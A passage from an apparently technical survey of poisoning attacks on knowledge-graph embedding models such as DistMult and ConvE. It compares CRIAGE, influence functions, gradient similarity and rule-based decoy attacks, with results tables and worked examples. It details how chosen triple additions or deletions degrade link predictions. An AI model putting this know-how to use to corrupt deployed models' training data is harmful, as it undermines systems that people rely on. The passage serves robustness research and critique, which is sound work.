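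### Comparing the estimates with exact retraining

To test the accuracy of the estimates, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used two graphs small enough for repeated retraining, Nations (14 entities and 1,592 training triples) and Kinship (104 entities and 4,006 training triples). For each of ten random targets, they deleted the neighbouring triples one at a time, retrained the model after each deletion and recorded the true change in the target's score. They did the same for 200 random additions per target. They then ranked the candidate edits by their true effect and compared this ranking with each estimation method's ranking.

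The table gives the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Candidates ranked by | Nations, additions | Nations, deletions | Kinship, additions | Kinship, deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's score for the candidate | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Influence function without the Hessian | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
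| Full influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The full influence function, a general method for estimating the effect of a training example, uses a Hessian over all the model's parameters, while CRIAGE uses only those of o. The full method was slightly more accurate than CRIAGE on Nations and no better on Kinship, so assuming that only o's parameters change had little effect on accuracy in these tests. Dropping the Hessian altogether reduced accuracy far more, especially on Nations.

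The first row shows that a model's confidence in a triple had almost no relation to that triple's influence on its other predictions in these tests. The direct deletion score partly assumes that the triples a model is most confident about have the most influence. The CRIAGE formula may explain why they did not. If φ is close to 1, the factor 1 − φ is close to 0, so the triple has little effect on o.

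CRIAGE's main advantage over the full influence function is that it needs much less memory and time. With 200 numbers per vector, DistMult has about 8.2 million parameters on WN18, so a full Hessian would have about 67 trillion entries. CRIAGE uses only the Hessian for o, which has 40,000. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested the full version, it ran out of memory once vectors had more than about ten numbers. Its running time also grew with the square of the number of entities, while CRIAGE's hardly changed as the graph grew.

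The accuracy test used favourable conditions, though. Its vectors had only ten dimensions, and its graphs were dense, with about 114 training triples per entity on Nations and 39 on Kinship, compared with 3.5 on WN18. When an entity has so few triples, one edit can move its vector a long way, which makes a first-order estimate less reliable. The high correlations therefore do not show that CRIAGE ranks edits accurately on sparse graphs.

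### Raising a rival instead

The basic attack, CRIAGE-Add, looks for the addition that lowers the target's score most. CRIAGE-FT looks for the addition that most raises the score of a decoy triple, the false triple that the model ranks just behind the target. CRIAGE-Best compares the two attacks for each target and uses the one with the larger estimated change in score.

If the model ranks Lisbon first and Oslo second for (Ben, lives in, ?), CRIAGE-Add would add a triple that ends in Lisbon to push Lisbon's vector away. CRIAGE-FT would add one that ends in Oslo to pull Oslo's vector closer. Either edit can put Oslo first if it changes the city's score by more than the gap between the two scores.

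CRIAGE-FT lowered Hits@1 more than CRIAGE-Add in every comparison. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that the scores of false facts are easier to change because the graph contains no evidence to support them. A true target usually has such evidence, which an attacker must overcome with a single addition. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by comparing decoys whose objects appear in many triples with decoys whose objects appear in few.

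### Attacks on WN18 and YAGO3-10

Pezeshkpour and colleagues attacked DistMult and ConvE on WN18 and YAGO3-10 by adding one triple per target. One experiment targeted all 5,000 test triples, and the other targeted the 100 triples that the model ranked first by the smallest margin over the best false competitor. The baselines included random additions and an "opposite" attack, which feeds −z to the inverter without estimating any effect. The table gives Hits@1 in percent.

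| Graph, model and targets | Clean | Random | Opposite | CRIAGE-Add | CRIAGE-FT | CRIAGE-Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO3-10, DistMult, all | 37.0 | 34.9 | 33.2 | 29.1 | 27.7 | 26.9 |
| YAGO3-10, DistMult, least certain | 100 | 87.6 | 84.1 | 58.0 | 50.5 | 49.3 |
| YAGO3-10, ConvE, all | 41.2 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 36.9 | 33.2 | 31.9 |
| YAGO3-10, ConvE, least certain | 100 | 83.0 | 81.9 | 61.5 | 57.4 | 54.8 |
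| WN18, DistMult, all | 93.1 | 91.1 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| WN18, DistMult, least certain | 100 | 90.4 | 91.0 | 81.2 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| WN18, ConvE, all | 93.3 | 90.1 | 88.9 | 87.8 | 80.0 | 79.1 |
| WN18, ConvE, least certain | 100 | 89.7 | 88.1 | 87.6 | 79.5 | 78.4 |

For DistMult on YAGO3-10, CRIAGE-Best lowered Hits@1 by 10.1 points across all test triples and by 50.7 points on the 100 least certain ones. The paper's introduction gives 50.7 for YAGO3-10 and 27.3 for WN18 as the largest reductions on the two graphs, without mentioning that both come from the least certain targets, whose rankings are the easiest to change. In the one-dimensional example, lowering the target's score by 0.44 changes the ranking only if a rival is within 0.44 of it. These 100 triples were chosen because they had a rival with a score close behind theirs, and even random additions lowered their Hits@1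 by 12.4 points.

On YAGO3-10, the attack lowered DistMult's Hits@1 by 10.1 points, but the model had ranked only 37% of the test triples first before the attack, so this was a relative drop of 27%. On WN18, Hits@1 fell by 15.2 points, a relative drop of only 16%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude from the results on all test triples that the YAGO3-10 models are more robust. This is true in percentage points, but the WN18 models are more robust in relative terms and for the least certain targets. Part of WN18's apparent robustness may come from its leaked inverses, which give many test triples strong support that one added triple cannot outweigh.

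The two experiments also differ in the total number of edits. One addition for each of 5,000 targets amounts to 3.5% of the training triples on WN18 and 0.5% on YAGO3-10. With so many additions in one graph, an edit meant for one target can affect others.

The triples that CRIAGE-Add chooses to add tend to be absurd. Against (Quincy Promes, was born in, Amsterdam), it chose a triple that gives Amsterdam as the gender of a Polish district. Against a flight connection to Boulia Airport, it chose one that makes a person a politician of the airport. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observe that most of the additions are attempts to change the type of the object, here from a place to something else. The formula favours such triples because 1 − φ is large for implausible ones. If plausibility means the clean model's probability, 1 − φ is the same quantity that Banerjee and colleagues later used as the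 risk of exposure. A simple check that rejects cities as genders would catch the first example.

The 2019 paper used deletions to explain predictions and to look for errors in the graph, but did not test them as attacks on these two graphs. To explain why a model predicts that a woman has a certain child, for instance, CRIAGE often picked out the triple that links her husband to the same child.

### Later tests and limits

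In practice, CRIAGE is limited to multiplicative models. The 2019 paper's appendix derives a version for TransE, but the experiments do not include it. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022) report in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* that the released code does not support TransE either.

The calculation can fail even on a multiplicative model. When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the public code on ConvE for their 2021 instance-attribution paper, it stopped with an error because the Hessian was singular (it had no inverse). Pezeshkpour and colleagues had written that the Hessian is positive definite in practice, which would guarantee an inverse. This may not hold on sparse graphs, because each triple that ends in o contributes to H in only one direction. If the code builds H from those triples alone, an embedding of 200 numbers needs at least 200 such triples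 before H can have an inverse, and WN18RR has about two training triples per entity. The same problem should affect DistMult, but the code did run on that model, possibly because rounding errors hid it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that CRIAGE's deletions did some damage to DistMult and its additions did almost none. They used the standard test and allowed edits around the target's subject as well as its object. In each pair, the first number is the MRR after random edits in the target's neighbourhood, and the second is the MRR after CRIAGE's edits.

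| | Deletion | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| FB15k-237 | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.65 / 0.66 |

The additions may look weaker than in 2019 partly because the targets were no longer the least certain ones. Another possible cause was the loss function, since CRIAGE's formula assumes binary cross-entropy and Bhardwaj and colleagues had trained with a different loss. When they retrained DistMult with binary cross-entropy and repeated the deletions, the MRR after the attack was 0.67 on WN18RR and 0.63 on FB15k-237, so the different loss explains little.

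The 2022 tests by Rossi and colleagues were less favourable to CRIAGE. They adapted its code to ComplEx, ran it on ComplEx and ConvE, and deleted one triple for each of 100 correct predictions. The table compares the resulting fall in MRR, from a starting value of 1, with the fall caused by their own version of Zhang and colleagues' direct deletion.

| | FB15k | WN18 | FB15k-237 | WN18RR | YAGO3-10 |
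|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx, CRIAGE | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.150 | 0.030 |
| ComplEx, direct deletion | 0.458 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.650 | 0.714 |
| ConvE, CRIAGE | 0.056 | 0.146 | 0.196 | 0.156 | 0.042 |
| ConvE, direct deletion | 0.232 | 0.752 | 0.195 | 0.750 | 0.799 |

CRIAGE matched direct deletion only for ConvE on FB15k-237. These results include no random baseline, so CRIAGE's smallest effects may be no better than chance. A likely cause of its weaker results is that this version considered only triples that end in the target's subject or object, whereas direct deletion considered the triples that involve the subject. In YAGO3-10, triples often end in a country or a gender that thousands of other triples share, so deleting one of them will hardly move the object's vector.

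The table also conflicts with the 2021 retest, in which direct deletion lowered ComplEx's MRR on WN18RR by only 0.14. The two teams' versions of the attack drew candidates from different sets of triples, so the comparison between CRIAGE and direct deletion depends heavily on the implementation. Bhardwaj and colleagues had found CRIAGE stronger than direct deletion for DistMult on WN18RR.

CRIAGE also returns exactly one triple (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi, 2025, *GRainsaCK*), but a prediction may rest on several. A comparison in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this limit explains only a small part of CRIAGE's weakness. The comparison deleted the triples that each method selected for 50 top-ranked predictions of ComplEx on FB15k-237. Kelpie (Rossi and colleagues, 2022) lowered MRR to 0.82 when it could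 delete several triples per prediction and to 0.88 when it could delete only one. Direct deletion, also with one triple, lowered it to 0.89. CRIAGE had the weakest effect, leaving MRR at 0.97 and 48 of the 50 predictions in first place.

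## Choosing edits by instance attribution

CRIAGE measures an edit's influence only through the vector of the target's object, and in practice it works on few models. Instance attribution is a broader family of methods that estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. Researchers had mostly used these methods to explain image and text classifiers. In their instance-attribution paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues used them to attack embedding models. The attacker computes an influence score for every triple in the target's neighbourhood and deletes the highest-scoring one. All the scores they tried require white-box access.

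### Similar triples and similar gradients

The cheapest scores assume that a training triple influenced the target if the model represents the two in similar ways. Comparing them requires a vector for each triple. A scoring function ends by reducing a vector to a single number, so leaving out that last step gives a feature vector F:

| Model | Feature vector F |
|---|---|
| DistMult | s ∘ r ∘ o |
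| ComplEx | Re(s ∘ r ∘ ō) |
| ConvE | c(s, r) ∘ o |
| TransE | −(s + r − o) |

Here ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and c(s, r) is the output of ConvE's network of filters. For a target t and a training triple x, the three instance-similarity scores are

dot: F(t) · F(x)

ℓ2: −‖F(t) − F(x)‖

cosine: F(t) · F(x) / (‖F(t)‖ ‖F(x)‖)

For an example in DistMult, take the earlier vectors for Ben (1, 2), "lives in" (2, 1) and Lisbon (3, 2), and let Ana be (0.5, 1.5), "friend of" (1, 2) and Carla (2, 5). The target (Ben, lives in, Lisbon) has the feature vector (1·2·3, 2·1·2) = (6, 4). Two training triples in its neighbourhood get these scores:

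| Training triple | F | Dot | ℓ2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Ana, lives in, Lisbon) | (3, 3) | 30 | −3.2 | 0.98 |
| (Ben, friend of, Carla) | (2, 20) | 92 | −16.5 | 0.63 |

The dot score picks Ben's friendship with Carla because that triple has a long feature vector. Deleting it would be a poor choice because Carla is the evidence for Oslo, the target's main rival. The other two scores pick Ana's triple.

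A second family of methods compares gradients instead of feature vectors. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on triple x with respect to all the model's parameters. A training step of size α on x changes the parameters by −α g(x), which changes the loss on the target triple t by about −α g(t) · g(x). If the two gradients point the same way, training on x also makes the target more plausible. Bhardwaj and colleagues again use the dot product, negative distance and cosine, here between g(t) and g(x).

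### Influence functions

Gradient similarity ignores the other training triples, which may counteract the effect of x or compensate for its absence. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, take them into account. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions to modern machine learning.

The derivation resembles that of CRIAGE. If x receives a small extra weight ε, the parameters move by some Δ until the gradient of the average loss is zero again:

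HΔ + ε g(x) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g(x)

H is the Hessian of the average loss over all the parameters. Each of the n training triples has weight 1/n, so removing x means setting ε to −1/n. The loss on the target then rises by about (1/n) g(t) · H⁻¹g(x). The factor 1/n is the same for every candidate, which leaves the influence score

g(t) · H⁻¹g(x)

Suppose a model has two parameters, H has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and g(t) is (1, 1). One training triple has the gradient (2, 0) and another has (0, 1). The dot products of these gradients with g(t) are 2 and 1, but the triples' influence scores are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/0.5 = 2. The order reverses because the other triples constrain the first parameter more than the second.

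H is far too large to store or invert, so Koh and Liang use Hessian-vector products instead. The product of H and a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction of v. A program can calculate it in about the time it takes to calculate a gradient, without writing out H. Since H is symmetric, the attacker can also compute u = H⁻¹g(t) once per target and then score each candidate x as u · g(x).

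To find u from Hessian-vector products alone, Koh and Liang use an algorithm called LiSSA. It starts with u₀ = g(t) and repeats

uⱼ = g(t) + (I − H)uⱼ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix. Each step replaces H with the Hessian of a small random sample of training examples. With a single parameter, H = 0.5 and g(t) = 1, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer of 1/0.5 = 2.

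The procedure fails where the loss curves downwards, as it can in embedding models. If H is −0.2, the values are 1, 2.2 and 3.64, and they keep growing. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces H with H + λI, as in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). With λ = 0.5, the values settle at 3.33, but this is the inverse of the damped curvature, 0.3, and not of −0.2. A large λ makes the result depend more on λ than on H. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) instead uses the Gauss–Newton Hessian, an approximation that has no downward curvature under the usual losses.

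### What one deletion did

Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the standard test on four models and two graphs, with one deletion per target. The results for TransE on WN18RR again come from only 15 targets. The table gives the targets' MRR after retraining, with random deletions in each target's neighbourhood as the baseline.

| Deletion chosen by | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
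| **WN18RR** | | | | |
| Random choice | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Dot | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| ℓ2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Cosine | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Gradient dot | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Gradient ℓ2 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| **FB15k-237** | | | | |
| Random choice | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
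| Dot | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| ℓ2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Cosine | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Gradient dot | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Gradient ℓ2 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Influence function | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

On WN18RR, deleting one triple chosen by cosine similarity cut DistMult's MRR to 0.25, compared with 0.87 for deleting a random neighbour. Hits@1 fell to 0.16. Many of the targets that lost first place fell well down the list, since their reciprocal ranks must have averaged about 0.11, which corresponds to a rank of about 9. CRIAGE's deletions were much weaker. Even when DistMult used the loss function that CRIAGE assumes, they left an MRR of 0.67, compared with 0.12 for cosine. The only older attack that was competitive was direct deletion, and only on TransE.

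On FB15k-237, no score beat the random baseline by more than 0.10, and random deletions alone did much of the damage (a later section explains why). Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the difference between the graphs to density, because a prediction on FB15k-237 probably depends on a group of triples, and deleting one leaves most of the group in place.

### Why the cheap scores worked

The scores differ enormously in cost. These are the times in seconds to choose deletions for DistMult's 100 targets:

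| Method | WN18RR | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Cosine | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Direct deletion | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| CRIAGE | 2.2 | 75 |
| Gradient dot | 7.4 | 109 |
| Gradient cosine | 9.5 | 141 |
| Influence function | 4,752 | 4,750 |

Influence functions are slow because LiSSA needs the equivalent of one pass through the training data for each target. On DistMult, they took 79 minutes and did no more damage than the ℓ2 score, which took 0.06 seconds. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the Hessian may be unnecessary and that shallow models are vulnerable even to naive attacks.

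A more specific explanation is that most of the scores selected the same triple. WN18RR has no inverse relations, but it does have symmetric ones, whose triples often appear in both directions. In an example from Li and colleagues, the target is (feverish, derivationally related form, pyrexia), and the training graph contains (pyrexia, derivationally related form, feverish). Deleting this reversed triple removes the most direct evidence for the target.

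In DistMult, a triple and its mirror have identical feature vectors, because s ∘ r ∘ o doesn't depend on the order of s and o. The mirror therefore gets the best possible cosine (1) and distance (0). The same holds in ComplEx if the relation's vector has no imaginary part, which is how ComplEx naturally represents a symmetric relation. A neighbour with a longer feature vector can still get a higher dot score than the mirror.

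This would also explain why cosine and ℓ2 failed on ConvE for WN18RR, where they did slightly less damage than random deletions. ConvE passes the subject through its filters but not the object, so a triple and its mirror can have very different feature vectors. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the failure more generally to ConvE's deeper architecture. Their gradient scores did work on ConvE, perhaps because the training loss for each triple covers predicting both the object from the subject and the subject from the object. By that description, a triple and its mirror have the same loss and the same gradient. The paper does not report how many deleted triples were mirrors, so this explanation is untested.

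Damping may be another reason why influence functions gained so little. If λ is much larger than the curvature, H + λI is close to λI, and the influence function ranks candidates in the same order as the gradient dot product. The two methods left the same MRR, to two decimals, on DistMult and ComplEx for both graphs. The experiments therefore show that this damped estimate was not worth the extra computation, but an exact Hessian could still be useful. In the CRIAGE experiments, dropping the Hessian made the ranking of edits much less accurate on the small Nations graph. That need not conflict with the results here, because an attacker with one deletion needs only the top of the ranking to be right.

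Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, had already found that unnormalised scores can do badly on classifiers. They checked how often the highest-scoring training example belonged to the class the model had predicted. When they compared last-hidden-layer features, the classes matched 58% of the time with the dot product and 89% with cosine. Comparing gradients raised these rates to 70% and 99.6%, while influence functions reached only 37%. The dot score's failure on embedding models fits this pattern, but on those models the gradient dot product did about as well as the gradient cosine. The test also measures whether an explanation would seem sensible to a user, not how much damage deleting the example would do.

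A 2025 retest by Li and colleagues appears to contradict the ConvE result, but it is weak evidence against influence functions. It reports an MRR of 0.86 for ConvE on WN18RR after deletions by influence function, compared with 0.22 in 2021. The results under that label probably come from an instance-similarity score, because they closely resemble those of the 2021 ℓ2 score. On FB15k-237, they match its MRR and Hits@1 exactly for ConvE and TransE.

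### Turning an influential triple into an addition

An influence score applies to triples already in the graph, so it can't directly rank additions. Bhardwaj and colleagues start from the most influential neighbour, keep the entity it shares with the target, and replace the other entity with the most dissimilar one in the graph. If (Ana, lives in, Lisbon) is the most influential neighbour of (Ben, lives in, Lisbon), the attacker might replace Ana with Oslo and add (Oslo, lives in, Lisbon). The most dissimilar entity is the one with the lowest cosine similarity for multiplicative models and the greatest distance for TransE. On FB15k-237, the attacker compares about 14,500 entities instead of scoring millions of possible triples.

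The added triple is meant to counteract the influential one, and DistMult's algebra shows how this could work. Training on (Ana, lives in, Lisbon) pulls Lisbon's vector in the direction of Ana ∘ "lives in". If the vector of the entity replacing Ana were exactly −Ana, the added triple would pull Lisbon's vector in the opposite direction. But real graphs rarely contain an exact opposite, and the original triple stays in the graph and keeps pulling.

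The additions did far less damage than the deletions. The table again gives MRR, with random additions in the target's neighbourhood as the baseline.

| Addition chosen by | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WN18RR** | | | | |
| Random choice | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Cosine | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Gradient ℓ2 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Influence function | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
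| **FB15k-237** | | | | |
| Random choice | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Cosine | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gradient ℓ2 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Influence function | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

On WN18RR, the best additions lowered the MRR of the multiplicative models by 0.11 to 0.14, while random additions hardly changed it. Mirror triples may partly explain why the damage was so limited. Li and colleagues, who also found additions weak on this graph, suggest that these reverse links give the targets support that is hard to destabilise.

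On TransE, no chosen addition did better than the random ones on WN18RR. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to hierarchical relations such as "has part". In 13 of the 15 cases they examined, the influential triple had the same relation as the target. For a target (s, has part, o), the influential triple might be (s₁, has part, s), which places s one level below s₁. Deleting it breaks that link in the hierarchy. The attack's addition, (s₂, has part, s), gives s another parent but leaves it at the same level, so TransE can still use the hierarchy to rank the target correctly. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because with 15 targets the gap between 0.76 and 0.87 is about what you would see if three more targets slipped from first place to second.

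### Gradient Rollback

*Explaining Neural Matrix Factorization with Gradient Rollback* (Lawrence, Sztyler and Niepert, 2020) proposed another way to estimate influence, called Gradient Rollback. During training, the method adds up every change that each triple makes to the vectors of its subject, relation and object. To estimate the effect of deleting x, it subtracts the changes that x made and recomputes the target's score. Suppose x is (Ana, lives in, Lisbon) and it raised the first coordinate of Lisbon's vector by 0.3 over training. Subtracting this changes the vector from (3, 2) to (2.7, 2), and the DistMult score of the target (Ben, lives in, Lisbon) falls from 10 to 9.4. The estimate assumes that the other triples would have made the same changes if x had been absent.

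Lawrence and colleagues prove that the expected error is smaller than a known bound on how much a model can change when one training example is missing, but the bound may be large, so the error isn't guaranteed to be small. The record also takes a lot of memory. They describe it as about the size of the model's parameters, but by their formula, with vectors of 200 numbers on FB15k-237, it would hold 163 million numbers, about 55 times as many as DistMult has parameters.

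To test Gradient Rollback, they deleted the triples it selected, retrained from scratch, and counted how often the model's top prediction changed. In each pair below, the first percentage is for randomly chosen adjacent triples and the second is for Gradient Rollback. Adjacent triples here include those that share only the target's relation.

| | Nations, 1 deletion | Nations, 10 deletions | FB15k-237, 1 deletion | FB15k-237, 10 deletions |
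|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 18 / 38 | 36 / 83 | 35 / 38 | 45 / 58 |
| ComplEx | 13 / 38 | 47 / 85 | 69 / 65 | 70 / 81 |

The method clearly worked on Nations. In a separate test on that dataset, with a DistMult model that CRIAGE could handle, it also changed more top predictions than CRIAGE did (27% against 16% with one deletion). On FB15k-237, however, a single deletion was hardly better than a random one.

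When Bhardwaj and colleagues used Gradient Rollback to attack DistMult, it did less damage than choosing random neighbours. It left MRR at 0.68 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.66 for random neighbours, and at 0.95 on WN18RR, compared with 0.87. The FB15k-237 result is consistent with the original experiments, which did not include WN18RR. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the method fails because it ignores the target, but the published version recomputes the target's score. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the method's record of the changes each triple causes is accurate only if the model trains on one triple at a time, since a larger batch mixes the changes from many triples.

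### Explanations that double as attacks

A deletion attack and an explanation of a prediction can be the same set of triples. Lonardi and colleagues define a necessary explanation as the smallest set of training triples whose removal, followed by retraining, worsens the prediction's rank most. They list the attribution attack as an explanation method alongside CRIAGE and Kelpie. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024) also uses the triples chosen by Zhang and colleagues' poisoning attack as explanations. Better methods for finding necessary explanations are therefore likely to give attackers better deletions too.

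*eXpath* (Sun, Shi and Tong, 2024) reports a large test of this kind. Its method finds paths of up to three triples between the target's subject and object, learns which kinds of path reliably predict the target's relation, and deletes the triples that support the most reliable ones. The test covered ComplEx, ConvE and TransE on four graphs, with 100 well-predicted triples for each combination of model and graph and results averaged over five runs. Across the 12 combinations, one deletion lowered MRR by an average of 49% with eXpath, 45% with direct deletion and 38% with Kelpie. CRIAGE averaged 8.5% on the eight combinations where it ran. The comparison does not include the attribution attack or random deletions.

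More deletions helped most where the graph was dense. On FB15k and FB15k-237, eXpath's average reduction rose from 22% with one deletion to 41% with up to four, while on WN18 and WN18RR it rose from 77% to 92%. Sun and colleagues also found that a single deletion lowered MRR by 49% on average when it had to involve the target's subject, compared with 41% for the object. This fits the earlier explanation of CRIAGE's weakness, that objects are often hubs with many other triples.

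Sun and colleagues compared the deletions chosen by two methods for each prediction and kept whichever did more damage, which increased the average reduction. Combining eXpath with Kelpie raised it from 49% to 55%. They interpret this as evidence that the methods find complementary explanations. But part of the gain must come from chance, because picking the worse of two retraining results would increase the measured damage even if both methods had chosen the same triple.

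Some predictions may have no short explanation of this kind. In the ComplEx experiment on FB15k-237, Lonardi and colleagues found that many of the 50 predictions kept their rank whichever method chose the deletions, even though Kelpie removed nearly four triples per prediction on average.

Full retraining takes a lot of computation, so some researchers test explanations in ways that need less. *KGExplainer* (2024) describes a test that retrains only the part of the graph within two steps of the target and freezes the relation vectors and the surrounding entities. This test could miss damage that spreads through the frozen parts, so its results are not directly comparable with those of a poisoning experiment. Influence estimates also have a constructive use in machine unlearning, which aims to erase certain triples from a trained model without retraining it. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Unlearning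 with Zeroth-order Information* (2025) defines an influence function for embedding models for this purpose.

Barile and colleagues object that deletion tests leave out the user. Their software prompts a large language model to guess the embedding model's prediction, first without the explanation and then with it. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a wrong guess into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. An attacker's best deletion could easily score 0. For instance, the mirror of a symmetric triple reveals the answer, but it scores 0 if the language model had already guessed correctly without it.

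## Exploiting symmetry, inversion and composition

The additions in the previous section were meant to cancel the evidence for a true link, but they did little damage. In their other 2021 paper, on inference patterns, Bhardwaj and colleagues strengthen a false competitor to the true link instead. CRIAGE-FT had already promoted a false competitor, but only by shifting a single vector. The newer attack uses regularities between relations that embedding models learn in training, and finding them requires white-box access.

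### Three patterns as rules

A pattern is a rule: if certain triples are in the graph, another one should be true as well. Logicians call the condition the body of the rule and the conclusion its head. The attack uses three patterns:

- Symmetry: (x, r, y) ⇒ (y, r, x)
- Inversion: (x, rᵢ, y) ⇒ (y, r, x)
- Composition: (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) ⇒ (x, r, y)

"Friend of" is symmetric, and "owns" is the inverse of "owned by". In the eight-triple graph, "works for" followed by "based in" composes to "lives in".

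To degrade a target (s, r, o), the attacker picks a decoy (s, r, o′) and adds the body of a rule whose head is that decoy. A model that has learned the rule should then raise the decoy's score, perhaps above the target's. Suppose the target is (Ben, lives in, Lisbon) and the decoy is (Ben, lives in, Oslo). The symmetry attack adds (Oslo, lives in, Ben). The inversion attack needs an inverse relation such as "home of" and adds (Oslo, home of, Ben). The composition attack adds (Ben, works for, Borealis), which combines with the existing triple (Borealis, based in, Oslo).

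Each target also gets a decoy on the subject side, (s′, r, o). Symmetry and inversion attacks therefore add two triples per target, and composition attacks add up to four.

### Finding the relations

The symmetry attack reuses the target's own relation. For the other two patterns, the attacker finds suitable relations by doing algebra on their vectors.

In an additive model, a true triple means that s + r ≈ o. If the inverse triple (o, rᵢ, s) is also true, then o + rᵢ ≈ s, so r + rᵢ ≈ 0. The attacker therefore picks the relation whose vector is closest to −r. For composition, the vectors of two relations applied in sequence must add up to roughly the target relation's vector, so r₁ + r₂ ≈ r. If "works for" is (1, 2) and "based in" is (1, −1), their sum is (2, 1), the vector of "lives in" in the first TransE example. The attacker tries every ordered pair of relations (121 on WN18RR and 56,169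 on FB15k-237) and keeps the pair whose sum is closest to r.

For multiplicative models, Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that s ∘ r ≈ o holds for a true triple. The conditions for inversion and composition then become r ∘ rᵢ ≈ (1, …, 1) and r₁ ∘ r₂ ≈ r. This assumption is harder to justify, because DistMult's score is a sum of products that can be large even when s ∘ r is far from o. DistMult also ignores the order of s and o, so it can fit two inverse relations by giving both the same vector r. The inversion condition would then require r ∘ r to consist of ones, which happens only if every coordinate of r is 1 or −1. The printed selection formula also appears to select the relation whose dot product with r is closest to 1, whereas a perfect inverse with 200 coordinates would have a dot product of 200.

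The search also returns a relation whether or not the graph contains a real inverse.

### Choosing the decoy

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried three ways to choose o′, including a rank method and a cosine method. The rank method takes o′ from the false triple ranked just below the target, as CRIAGE-FT does, because a small increase in that triple's score may move it above the target. The cosine method picks the entity whose vector has the lowest cosine similarity to the vector of o.

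The soft truth method looks for a rule that the model currently breaks. It turns each triple's score into a truth value between 0 and 1, φ = σ(f), and combines these values with fuzzy logic. The value of "a and b" is φ(a)φ(b), and the value of "a implies b" is

φ(a ⇒ b) = 1 − φ(a)(1 − φ(b))

This value is low only when the body is plausible and the head is not. For example, a body score of 0.9 and a head score of 0.1 give 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.19. The attacker computes the value for every possible o′ and picks the o′ with the lowest value.

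DistMult always gives the body and head of a symmetry rule the same score, so this method cannot find a broken symmetry rule. If both have the value p, the formula becomes 1 − p + p², which is lowest at p = 0.5. The method therefore picks the decoy for which p is closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain.

### Choosing the bridging entity

A composition attack adds (s, r₁, o″) and (o″, r₂, o′), so it needs a bridging entity o″ as well as a decoy o′. The soft truth method has to choose both, and FB15k-237 has about 210 million such pairs. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid trying them all by grouping the candidates for o″ into clusters (between 50 and 300, depending on the model and graph). They find the best decoy for each cluster and keep the best of these. They then choose the o″ that gives the rule the highest soft truth score, reasoning that this entity satisfies the pattern.

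However, this favours the wrong entities under the formula. Once the decoy is fixed, the value of the head is constant, so the score is highest when the body is least plausible (in logic, a rule with a false condition counts as true). If the decoy has a value of 0.1, a bridge whose two triples each have a value of 0.9 gives the rule a score of 0.27, while one whose triples each have a value of 0.1 gives it 0.99. The attacker would pick the second bridge, which is a poor way to suggest that the decoy follows from known facts. Bhardwaj and colleagues infer from the results of the attack that this step could be improved, but they do not mention this problem.

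### Why a reversed triple works on DistMult

For DistMult, the symmetry attack needs no learned rule, because the order of multiplication makes no difference:

f(o′, r, s) = Σ o′ᵢ rᵢ sᵢ = f(s, r, o′)

Training on the reversed triple is therefore the same as training on the decoy. The attacker may not add the decoy itself, but filtered ranking treats the reversed triple as a different fact, so on DistMult the attack in effect bypasses the test protocol.

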